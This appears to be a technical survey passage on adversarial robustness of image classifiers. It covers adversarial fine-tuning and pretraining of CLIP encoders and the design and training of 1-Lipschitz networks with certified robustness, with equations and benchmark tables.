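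### The loss of accuracy on unperturbed images

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on unperturbed images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares published robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture and still finds a substantial loss. Among the benchmarks it covers, only CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 has robust models that match or beat the ordinary reference model.

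In the two-value example above, the loss of accuracy is unavoidable because the most accurate classifier relies on a non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a problem in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but only adversarial training finds it. The class separations that Yang and colleagues measured suggest that the usual image datasets may be closer to this second case. If so, the loss of accuracy would come from limited data, network size or training methods.

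Results from larger networks and datasets support this explanation. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports 54.1% clean and 25.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, for an established adversarial training method with an 18-layer network. With a large vision transformer and generated images, Wu and colleagues improved both, reaching 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy. Their best model on CIFAR-10 had 95.76% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary models are close to 100%.

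Strengthening the TRADES penalty can trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy, but only within a narrow range. When Wu and colleagues raised it from 2 to 3 in a smaller model, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 94.35% and robust accuracy rose from 71.22% to 71.31%. Raising it to 6 lowered both, to 93.07% and 70.69%.

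## Making a pretrained encoder robust

The adversarial training described so far produces one network for one task. But many classifiers share an encoder pretrained on a large dataset, and each task adds only its own head. The encoder's developers may not know what the heads will be, so any robustness they provide has to be in the features.

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) considers an attacker who downloads a public encoder and uses it to craft perturbations that fool any classifier built on it. The most general attack of this kind perturbs an image so that its features match those of another, because every classifier built on the encoder must then give both images the same label.

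### Recovering an image from its features

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tried to match features in this way on ordinary and adversarially trained 50-layer networks. They started from an image $x_1$ and used gradient descent to bring its features close to those of another image $x_2$:

$$\min_\delta \|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2,$$

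where $R$ is the encoder. With the ordinary network, the result had nearly the same features as $x_2$ but still looked like $x_1$. With the robust network, the result came to look like $x_2$. When they limited the ℓ2 size of the change, the robust network's features came close to the target only at sizes far beyond the training radius.

Robust features are therefore approximately invertible, meaning that a search starting from another image or random noise can recover an image's main content from its features alone. The search also worked for images from classes absent from the training data, so the features describe more than the training labels require. The experiment doesn't rule out that a robust encoder gives some pairs of different images the same features, since gradient descent may have missed such pairs.

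### How CLIP classifies

Most recent work on robust shared encoders starts from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP's image encoder φ and text encoder ψ turn their inputs into lists of numbers of the same length, called embeddings. Training gives matching images and texts similar embeddings.

To classify an image, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The label is the class $k$ whose text $t_k$ has the highest cosine similarity to the image:

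$$s_k(x) = \frac{\phi(x) \cdot \psi(t_k)}{\|\phi(x)\|_2\,\|\psi(t_k)\|_2}.$$

The text embeddings serve as the weights of a linear head, so a new list of classes gives a new classifier without any training. This is called zero-shot classification. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured an average accuracy of 73.1% for a large version of CLIP on 13 datasets. The average fell to 0.0% under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 2/255.

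### Fine-tuning with and without labels

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced TeCoA, which fine-tunes the image encoder on a labelled dataset, usually ImageNet, that stands in for the unknown later tasks. It applies the min–max objective of adversarial training to the loss

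$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{\exp(s_y(x+\delta)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k(x+\delta)/\tau)},$$

where $y$ is the correct class, δ is the perturbation and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the probabilities favour the top class. The text encoder stays fixed.

Mao and colleagues reported an average gain of over 31 points in robust accuracy on ImageNet and 15 other datasets. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), their training used only two PGD steps and a radius of 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

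Schlarmann and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the TeCoA loss. It uses only the texts for the ImageNet classes, so training can distort the features that other classes depend on. It also doesn't depend on the length of the image embedding, so that length can change arbitrarily and disrupt systems that use the embedding without normalizing it.

Their alternative, FARE, uses neither labels nor texts. It penalizes the distance between the perturbed image's embedding and the embedding that the original CLIP, $\phi_0$, gives the unperturbed image:

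$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

Since a perturbation of zero is allowed, a low loss also keeps the embeddings of unperturbed images close to the originals. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if an embedding moves from $u$ to $v$, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most

$$\frac{2\,\|u-v\|_2}{\max(\|u\|_2, \|v\|_2)}.$$

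If the original embedding has length 10 and no perturbation moves the new embedding more than 0.1 from it, each similarity changes by at most 0.02. Any class that led by more than 0.04 therefore keeps its lead, whatever the other classes are. As with any training that relies on PGD, a low loss does not prove that the new embedding stays this close.

The table compares encoders that Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet. They attacked the encoders with two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, running each for 100 steps. Both attacks are versions of APGD, an automatically tuned form of PGD.

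| Encoder (training radius) | ImageNet, unperturbed | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 other datasets, unperturbed | 13 others, 2/255 | 13 others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

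At a training radius of 4/255, TeCoA lowered clean accuracy on the other datasets by 18.9 points and FARE lowered it by 12.0. TeCoA was much more robust on ImageNet, whose labels it had used. FARE's slight lead in robust accuracy on the other datasets at 4/255 comes almost entirely from PCAM, a two-class medical dataset on which even the original CLIP scored only 52.0%. FARE scored 50.0% on PCAM without an attack and 50.2% with one, as would a classifier that gave nearly every image the same label. Without PCAM, the two methods tie at about 31% robust accuracy.

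The averages also hide large differences between datasets in how much clean accuracy changes. FARE trained at 4/255 kept all of CLIP's accuracy on Caltech-101, a dataset of images of everyday objects, but accuracy on satellite images fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) suggests that such losses occur because adversarial fine-tuning makes the encoder far less sensitive to pixel changes, which also makes its features less expressive. FARE preserves more of this sensitivity than TeCoA.

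### Newer training objectives

Several later methods combine TeCoA's use of labels with FARE's aim of staying close to the original model. PMG-AFT adds a penalty when the class probabilities move away from those of the original CLIP, and AGFT replaces the correct labels with CLIP's own softened probabilities. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, add a weighted distance to the TeCoA loss:

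$$L_{\text{TRAG}} = L_{\text{TeCoA}} + \lambda\, d^\top M_x\, d,$$

where $d$ is the difference between the normalized embedding of the perturbed image and the original embedding of the unperturbed one. The matrix $M_x$ sets the penalty for each direction. To build it, Cui and colleagues measure how the text embedding of each ImageNet class name moves when its input changes slightly. Directions in which the text embeddings move most get the largest penalties, and the class names that best match the image count most.

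They compared the methods on a smaller CLIP model, using ImageNet and 15 other datasets. They trained and tested at a radius of 2/255, using the same two kinds of attack as Schlarmann and colleagues for the test, but with only 20 steps each.

| Method | Unperturbed | 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 65.6% | 0.4% |
| TeCoA | 49.2% | 26.3% |
| FARE | 57.1% | 29.3% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.1% | 32.0% |
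| AGFT | 56.4% | 33.6% |
| TRAG with equal penalties in all directions | 58.7% | 34.4% |
| TRAG | 59.6% | 35.1% |

The version of TRAG with equal penalties is close to a combination of TeCoA and FARE, and it has most of TRAG's lead over either one. Weighting the penalties by direction adds less than a percentage point to each figure. At a radius of 4/255, TRAG had 54.6% clean accuracy and 22.2% robust accuracy.

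Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, instead imitate CLIP's pretraining. Their method, AdvFLYP, uses a million image–text pairs from the web. For a batch of $N$ pairs, with $s_{ij}$ the similarity between perturbed image $i$ and text $j$, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N \left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

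The first term trains the model to pick the right text for each image, and the second trains it to pick the right image for each text. The attack perturbs all the images in the batch together to raise this loss. On 14 datasets, AdvFLYP reduced clean accuracy from 62.0% to 54.3%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 was 34.9%, compared with 32.2% for TeCoA. Penalizing changes in both the embeddings and the predicted probabilities raised clean accuracy to 55.8% and accuracy under attack to 37.7%. Under larger perturbations, this version's accuracy fell to 20.4% at 2/255 and 4.0% at 4/255.

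AdvFLYP does not outperform the other methods in every comparison. When Cui and colleagues fine-tuned another CLIP model on image–text pairs with each method, AdvFLYP reached 29.0% robust accuracy, ahead of TeCoA at 25.9% but behind PMG-AFT at 32.5%.

SAFT, from Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, replaces the single text for each class with richer descriptions. A language model writes several descriptions of the class, and SAFT keeps the five whose embeddings are closest to that of the class name. The attack then lowers the image's average similarity to these descriptions, and training raises it:

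$$L_{\text{SAFT}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^M \cos\big(\phi(x+\delta),\, \psi(t_y^{(m)})\big),$$

where $M$ is the number of descriptions. The motivation was a test on six animal classes. Perturbations aimed at "a photo of a…" always lowered the similarity to that text, but lowered the similarity to richer descriptions for only 64.8% of the images.

Zhang and colleagues tested SAFT only at a perturbation size of 1/255. On 15 datasets, its clean accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 58.7% for FARE. Its robust accuracy under 100-step PGD was 35.4%, 3.9 points above the next best method, TGA-ZSR, which also keeps the encoder's attention on the same parts of the image as the original CLIP. Under AutoAttack, SAFT's accuracy was 30.1% and its lead shrank to 1.2 points.

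Even the AutoAttack figures may be too high. PMG-AFT scored 19.2% on ImageNet under AutoAttack but 15.0% under PGD, so if both tests used the same model and images, AutoAttack missed some perturbations that PGD found. The results for TGA-ZSR, whose loss SAFT builds on, also conflict. Zhang and colleagues measured 28.9% under AutoAttack, while Xing and colleagues, who trained their own version on ImageNet, measured 37.9% under PGD and 0.1% under AutoAttack.

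### Adversarial pretraining on web-scale data

All these methods start from features that CLIP learned without perturbations. Another option is to perturb the images during pretraining. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested both kinds of encoder inside LLaVA, a system that passes image features to a language model so that it can describe images and answer questions about them.

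The table gives average scores on two captioning and four question-answering datasets, with 500 images from each. Caption scores use CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions. The 4/255 column uses one 100-step APGD attack. The 8/255 columns use a stronger attack that tries several reference answers, then attacks the images on which those attempts failed again at higher numerical precision.

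| Encoder and adversarial training | Captions, unperturbed | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 8/255 | Answers, unperturbed | Answers, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, none | 100.3 | 9.6 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 36.6 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| FARE, CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet | 87.6 | 55.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXL-H, web-scale, then ImageNet | 82.9 | 70.7 | 32.9 | 44.6% | 21.3% |
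| AdvXLCLIP-L, web-scale only | 96.1 | 81.5 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the FARE encoder, so its large lead is good evidence for adversarial pretraining. Malik and colleagues conclude that training on images and texts together is the critical factor, and that scale alone is not enough. Their results do not separate the effect of training with texts from the effect of scale, because the encoder trained without texts was also smaller and saw far less data.

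A final stage of additional adversarial training on ImageNet made the web-scale encoder AdvXL-H worse. Its score fell from 100.0 to 82.9 on unperturbed captions and from 44.2 to 32.9 under the strong attack.

### Adding a new head or fine-tuning again

Two theoretical results suggest that a classifier head trained without attacks can be robust if its encoder is robust. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) proves this for a simple network when the new task has the same underlying features as the pretraining task, and shows that ordinary pretraining does not provide this robustness. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that a deep enough linear transformer, a simplified model, can approach the best possible robust accuracy on new tasks using only unperturbed examples. The new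 tasks must come from the same mathematical family as the pretraining tasks.

In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) trained new linear heads on an encoder that was robust on ImageNet. They measured how far attacks moved the encoder's features and how much attacks on the whole classifier raised its loss.

| New task | Mean feature movement | Rise in loss |
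|---|---|---|
| Intel Image (photographs of scenes) | 2.75 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 4.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothes) | 53.2 | 9.4 |

The encoder stayed robust on the scene photographs but not on the two sets of small images, which differ greatly from ImageNet. An encoder trained on CIFAR-100, which also has small images, transferred well to all three tasks. Measuring how far the features move requires no labels, so a developer can check an encoder on a new kind of image before training a head. Penalizing large weights in the head reduced the rise in loss on CIFAR-10 from 4.14 to 3.57.

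Changing the encoder itself is riskier. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) traces the robustness of adversarially trained networks to their encoders. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) recounts that retraining only the last layer and the normalization layers preserved or even improved robustness on the new task, but retraining more of the network sharply reduced both accuracy and robustness. The 2019 paper avoided much of this loss with a lifelong-learning method that discourages the encoder from forgetting its original features.

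Even adversarial fine-tuning can damage a robust encoder. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA on perturbed images with the encoder frozen, its caption score under the strong attack was 43.5. Updating the encoder as well lowered the score to 35.1.

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) replaced the layers of ordinary CLIP one by one with those from TeCoA and FARE encoders, and found that most of the robustness came from the very first layers. Freezing only those layers might not be enough, because later layers could amplify the small changes that remain.

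### Choosing between fine-tuning and adversarial pretraining

Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining. FARE's training took about 0.2% of the computation used to pretrain CLIP, and Cui and colleagues trained their smaller model in about four hours on two consumer graphics cards. FARE also keeps the embeddings close enough to CLIP's that an existing system can use the new encoder without retraining.

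A robust encoder can be enough to stop attacks at small radii. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce a chosen sentence, using 10,000 attack steps on each of 150 image-sentence pairs. At 4/255, every attempt succeeded with the original CLIP and none succeeded with CLIP fine-tuned with FARE at that radius. Malik and colleagues found that such attacks largely succeed against FARE at 8/255.

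For larger radii, an encoder with web-scale adversarial pretraining is the better choice if the developer can retrain the parts of the system that use its features. The encoders Malik and colleagues tested are public, so most developers would not have to do the pretraining themselves. Malik and colleagues propose screening candidates by fitting a linear map from each encoder's features to CLIP's and then attacking the resulting zero-shot classifier. They screened with only ten-step PGD at 1/255, so a developer who needs robustness at 8/255 should repeat the screening with a stronger attack at that radius.

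If the encoder will serve only one classification task and labels are available, training on those labels will probably make it more robust than preserving CLIP's general features. On ImageNet at 4/255, TeCoA's robust accuracy was 11 points higher than FARE's.

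## Building networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant

Adversarial training makes features harder to move, but it does not guarantee a limit on how far they can move. A network has such a guarantee if each of its layers can stretch a change in its input by at most a known factor. Its scores then give a certified radius directly, without an attack or search.

### From the margin to a certified radius

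Let $F$ be the function that turns an input into class scores, and suppose its Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm is at most $L$. A perturbation $r$ then changes the list of scores by some $v$ with $\|v\|_2 \le L\|r\|_2$. The lead of the predicted class $c$ over a rival $j$ changes by $v_c - v_j$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|v_c - v_j| \le \sqrt{2}\,\|v\|_2 \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|r\|_2.$$

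The smallest lead over any rival is the margin $M(x)$, so the label cannot change as long as

$$\|r\|_2 < \frac{M(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The √2 is there because the score change that most reduces the lead lowers the top score and raises the runner-up by the same amount. A change of length 1 can move each score by about 0.71, which cuts the lead by √2, or about 1.41. With scores of 7, 4 and 1 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the lead is 3 and the certified radius is 3/√2, or about 2.12.

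Brau and colleagues give the same result for other norms, with √2 replaced by $2^{1/q}$, where $\ell_q$ is the dual of the chosen norm. The factor is 2 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ1, and the Lipschitz constant must be measured in the chosen norm. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also states the theorem for general norms. Most work uses ℓ2 because the matrices that preserve ℓ2 length are easy to describe.

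In the earlier example, a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate the ordinary ResNet-56's margin of 10.2. The margin fell by about 146 per unit of perturbation on average, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at least 146/√2, or about 103. At the same image, the network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

Networks of the second kind are called 1-Lipschitz. The choice of 1 is arbitrary because rescaling the scores does not change the radius.

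### Multiplying the constants of the layers

If one layer can at most double a change in its input and the next can at most triple it, the two together can multiply it by at most 6. The Lipschitz constant of a network is therefore no larger than the product of its layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is the spectral norm (largest singular value) of its weight matrix, and ReLU's constant is 1.

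The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose the first layer doubles the first value and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. These overestimates multiply over dozens of layers.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is intractable in general. Semidefinite programming gives a tighter bound by treating the layers jointly, but in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note that the computation for its main step grows with the cube of the number of activation functions. They propose constraints on each layer that require less computation. Even a perfect bound would not make the ResNet-56 robust,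 because its decision boundary is within about 0.07 of the image.

Most designs therefore build the network from orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the bound of 1 is exact for the linear layers. Keeping the weights small would also satisfy the bound, but if each of 30 layers shrank every difference by 10%, only about 4% of the original difference would reach the head, and the margins would be tiny.

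### Three ways to keep weights orthogonal

**A penalty.** Training can add a term that grows as the weights $W$ depart from orthogonality:

$$R(W) = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2,$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With β = ½ and a learning rate of ½, a gradient step on this term alone changes each singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

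In practice, the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality again, and there is time for only a few correcting steps after each update, so the weights end up only approximately orthogonal. If each of 30 layers has a spectral norm of 1.02, the network's Lipschitz bound is 1.81, which reduces every certified radius by 45%.

**A parameterization.** Here the optimizer adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and a formula turns θ into an orthogonal weight matrix. The Cayley transform is one such formula:

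$$W = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1}, \qquad A = \theta - \theta^\top.$$

Flipping $A$ across its diagonal reverses its sign, which makes $W^\top$ the inverse of $W$. For example, if the upper-right entry of a 2×2 matrix θ is 0.5 and the lower-left entry is 0, then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of $W$ have length one and are at right angles to each other. The diagonal of θ has no effect, because it cancels in $A$. The matrix exponential of $A$ is also orthogonal and can replace the Cayley transform.

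Ordinary gradient descent works on θ without changes, and after training one can compute $W$ once and store it. During training, though, every pass through the network includes the formula. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, reduce this cost with

$$W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top,$$

which reverses the directions spanned by the columns of $V$ and leaves the directions at right angles to them alone. If $V$ has few columns, the matrix to invert is small. A single layer of this kind cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, but a network can stack many of them.

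*Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) avoids the inverse. Its method, AOL, scales down each column of θ just enough to guarantee a spectral norm of at most 1, so the layer may shrink some inputs.

**Updates along the orthogonal matrices.** The third approach trains $W$ directly but changes the optimizer. For a gradient $G$ and a step size α, the update is

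$$W \leftarrow W \exp\!\big(-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}(W^\top G - G^\top W)\big).$$

Suppose $W$ is the 2×2 identity matrix, $G$ has rows (3, 2) and (0, 1), and α is 0.1. An ordinary gradient step would give rows (0.7, −0.2) and (0, 0.9), which are not orthogonal. The formula keeps only the part of the gradient that rotates $W$, so the step rotates $W$ by 0.1 radians. The new rows of $W$ are about (0.995, −0.100) and (0.100, 0.995), so the weights stay orthogonal.

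### Convolutions and activations

A convolution applies the same small set of weights, the kernel, at every position in an image. Orthogonalizing the kernel does not make the convolution orthogonal, so Lai and colleagues work with spatial frequencies instead. If the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution with $c$ channels multiplies the $c$ values at each frequency by a separate $c \times c$ matrix. A suitably scaled Fourier transform preserves length, so the convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when none of these matrices has a spectral norm above 1. Any of the formulas above can then make each matrix orthogonal. This requires a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer, with arithmetic on complex numbers.

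Activations between linear layers can shrink vectors even when they are 1-Lipschitz. ReLU, for example, turns (3, −4) into (3, 0), which cuts the length from 5 to 3. GroupSort instead sorts the values within small groups. With groups of two, it is usually called MaxMin and turns (−4, 3) into (3, −4). Sorting only rearranges values, so it preserves the length of the vector and of the gradients used in training.

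GroupSort can also compute the absolute value of $x$, which is the larger of $x$ and $-x$. According to Brau and colleagues, ReLU networks with constrained weights cannot do this while preserving the gradient's length. They recount a proof that GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output, but the proof uses the ℓ∞ norm and does not carry over directly to ℓ2. ReLU networks regain the ability to approximate these functions if they have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Whether such approximation is possible for functions with several outputs, such as the scores of a classifier with many classes, is an open question.

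### Why standard attention has no finite constant

In a transformer, each token (for images, a patch) takes a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products between tokens, so a small change to one token changes the weights more when the other tokens are large.

A small case shows the problem. Take three tokens with one value each, $t$, $s$ and $-s$, and set all the trained weights to 1. The first token's output is

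$$\frac{t\,e^{t^2} + s\,e^{ts} - s\,e^{-ts}}{e^{t^2} + e^{ts} + e^{-ts}}.$$

Near $t = 0$, this output changes by $(1 + 2s^2)/3$ per unit of $t$. The rate is 67 when $s$ is 10 and about 6,700 when $s$ is 100, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for every input. If the inputs have a limited range, as pixels do, the constant is finite but may be much too large to give a useful certificate.

Replacing the dot products in attention with negative squared distances makes it Lipschitz, but the bound increases with the number of tokens. Other designs replace every component of the transformer, including layer normalization, which can magnify small differences without limit when a token's values are nearly equal. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

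### Training for a larger radius

A certified radius can be valid but close to zero. To certify an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, the one usually tested on CIFAR-10, a 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of √2 × 36/255, or about 0.20. It can't raise its margins by scaling up its weights, as an ordinary network can, so it has to move the decision boundary.

Standard cross-entropy loss does little to encourage large margins in a network with a fixed Lipschitz constant. With two classes, raising the margin from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the probability of the correct class only from 0.52 to 0.57. A common remedy subtracts an offset $m$ from the correct class's score and divides all the scores by a temperature $t$ before computing the probabilities. With an offset of 0.2 and a temperature of 0.05, the same increase in margin raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.88. A higher temperature improves certification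 at large radii but reduces accuracy on unperturbed images.

The GloRo method adds an extra class whose score equals the score of the highest-scoring other class plus $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$. The predicted class beats the extra class only when the prediction can be certified at radius ε, so ordinary cross-entropy also trains the network for certification. A later method, EMMA, adjusts the offset for each competing class.

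Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz constraint limits how many images can have large margins at once, so rewarding ever larger margins on easy images can leave the others with smaller ones. Their logit annealing loss multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1 - p)^\beta$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class after the offset and temperature are applied. With β = 2, the factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but 0.01 at 0.9, so images that already have large margins soon have little influence on training.

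On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with an added reward for larger margins, and 0.284 with logit annealing. The radii varied more with the reward (variance 0.100) than with logit annealing (0.080).

### Scores that equal the distance

The best possible certificate would be the distance to the decision boundary. With two classes, the signed distance is this distance, taken as positive for inputs in one class and negative for inputs in the other. Its sign gives the label, and its absolute value is the size of the minimal perturbation. The factor √2 does not apply because the signed distance is a single score.

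The signed distance is 1-Lipschitz. If an input 4 units from the boundary moves by 1 unit, it is still at least 3 units away, by the triangle inequality. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves the general case, including for pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the boundary. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) uses the same function to show that any two-class classifier with a well-behaved boundary has a 1-Lipschitz score that gives the same labels. The Lipschitz constraint therefore doesn't rule out any such boundary, however complicated, although a particular network may be unable to represent the score.

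Two earlier examples have simple signed distances. Dividing the linear score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 by 5, the length of its weight vector, gives the signed distance to the boundary, so the score of 20 at the point (3, 4) becomes a distance of 4. For the concentric spheres, the signed distance to the boundary halfway between them is the length of the input minus 1.15.

A trained network has to approximate the signed distance, which almost everywhere changes by exactly one unit per unit of movement in its steepest direction. A 1-Lipschitz score can change more slowly, and its certificate is then too small. Brau and colleagues note that a smooth score whose gradient has length one around the boundary equals the signed distance near it.

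*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) trains a network to separate normal data from artificial points that fill the surrounding space, using a loss whose optimum yields the signed distance. Training on a finite sample may not reach that optimum, so we have to measure how close the network comes.

An attack can bound how far the score is from the true distance. If the score at an input is 0.20 and an attack changes the label with a perturbation of size 0.25, the true distance is between 0.20 and 0.25, so the score is at least 80% of that distance. A weak attack would make the score look less accurate than it is.

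### LipNeXt

Earlier 1-Lipschitz networks gained little from growing larger. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, attribute this partly to the cost of keeping weights orthogonal, and built a network that avoids both the parameterization formulas and convolutions. Each block works as follows:

1. Add a learned value for each position, so that the network can tell where in the image it is.
2. Multiply the channel values at every position by an orthogonal matrix $R$.
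3. Shift a sixteenth of the channels by one position in each of the four directions, wrapping around at the edges. Three quarters of the channels stay where they are.
4. Multiply by $R^\top$ and then by a second orthogonal matrix, and add a bias.
5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

The first four steps preserve the distance between any two inputs exactly, and the fifth never increases it. The shifts replace convolutions for combining information from neighbouring positions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel with wraparound edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly with its sign reversed. Certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6% without any shifts, and to 67.4% when every channel was shifted.

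The optimizer updates the matrices along the set of orthogonal matrices. Each update uses a matrix exponential, which the first few terms of a series approximate well because large networks train with small steps. The small errors add up, so once per pass through the data the optimizer replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. The certificate relies on the matrices being orthogonal, so its validity depends on the accuracy of the arithmetic.

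The table compares LipNeXt with AOL and with BRONet, which Lai and colleagues built from their reflection layers. The figures for perturbed CIFAR-10 images are certified robust accuracy at the given ℓ2 radius.

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Unperturbed | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
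| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, BRONet is 6.6 points ahead of AOL at 36/255, the two are nearly level at 72/255, and AOL is 6.5 points ahead at 108/255. This pattern probably reflects the training loss more than the layers. When Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of layer into similar networks and trained them all with the same loss and generated images, certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. One of the seven, SLL, is a relative of AOL and in its original form shared AOL's low clean accuracy and strong results at 108/255, but in the shared set-up its results were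 similar to the others'.

These radii are small. The usual test for adversarially trained networks uses an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to about twelve times 36/255. Conversely, a certified ℓ2 radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to about 0.65/255, less than one step of pixel brightness. So LipNeXt's 81.7% does not mean it is more robust than the adversarially trained networks that score about 75% under attack.

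On ImageNet, a LipNeXt model with about 2 billion parameters reached 41.0% accuracy on unperturbed images and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1. The earlier LiResNet, with 51 million parameters, reached 18.8% and 14.2%. Another LipNeXt model of about 2 billion parameters, trained for radius 36/255, reached 57.0% and 41.2% at that radius. BRONet reached 40.7% certified accuracy at the same radius with 86 million parameters and 2 million generated images. LipNeXt used no generated images on ImageNet, so adding them might improve its accuracy further.

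Hu and colleagues also varied LipNeXt's size on 400 ImageNet classes. Making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Going from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

### More data or a more flexible network

In the table above, quadrupling the size of LipNeXt trained without generated images improved results at radius 36/255 but worsened them at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, which suggests a shortage of data.

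Researchers had suspected that 1-Lipschitz networks were too inflexible. Fitting the training data generally seemed harder than generalizing from it, so *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) replaced MaxMin with a more expressive activation to try to raise certified accuracy.

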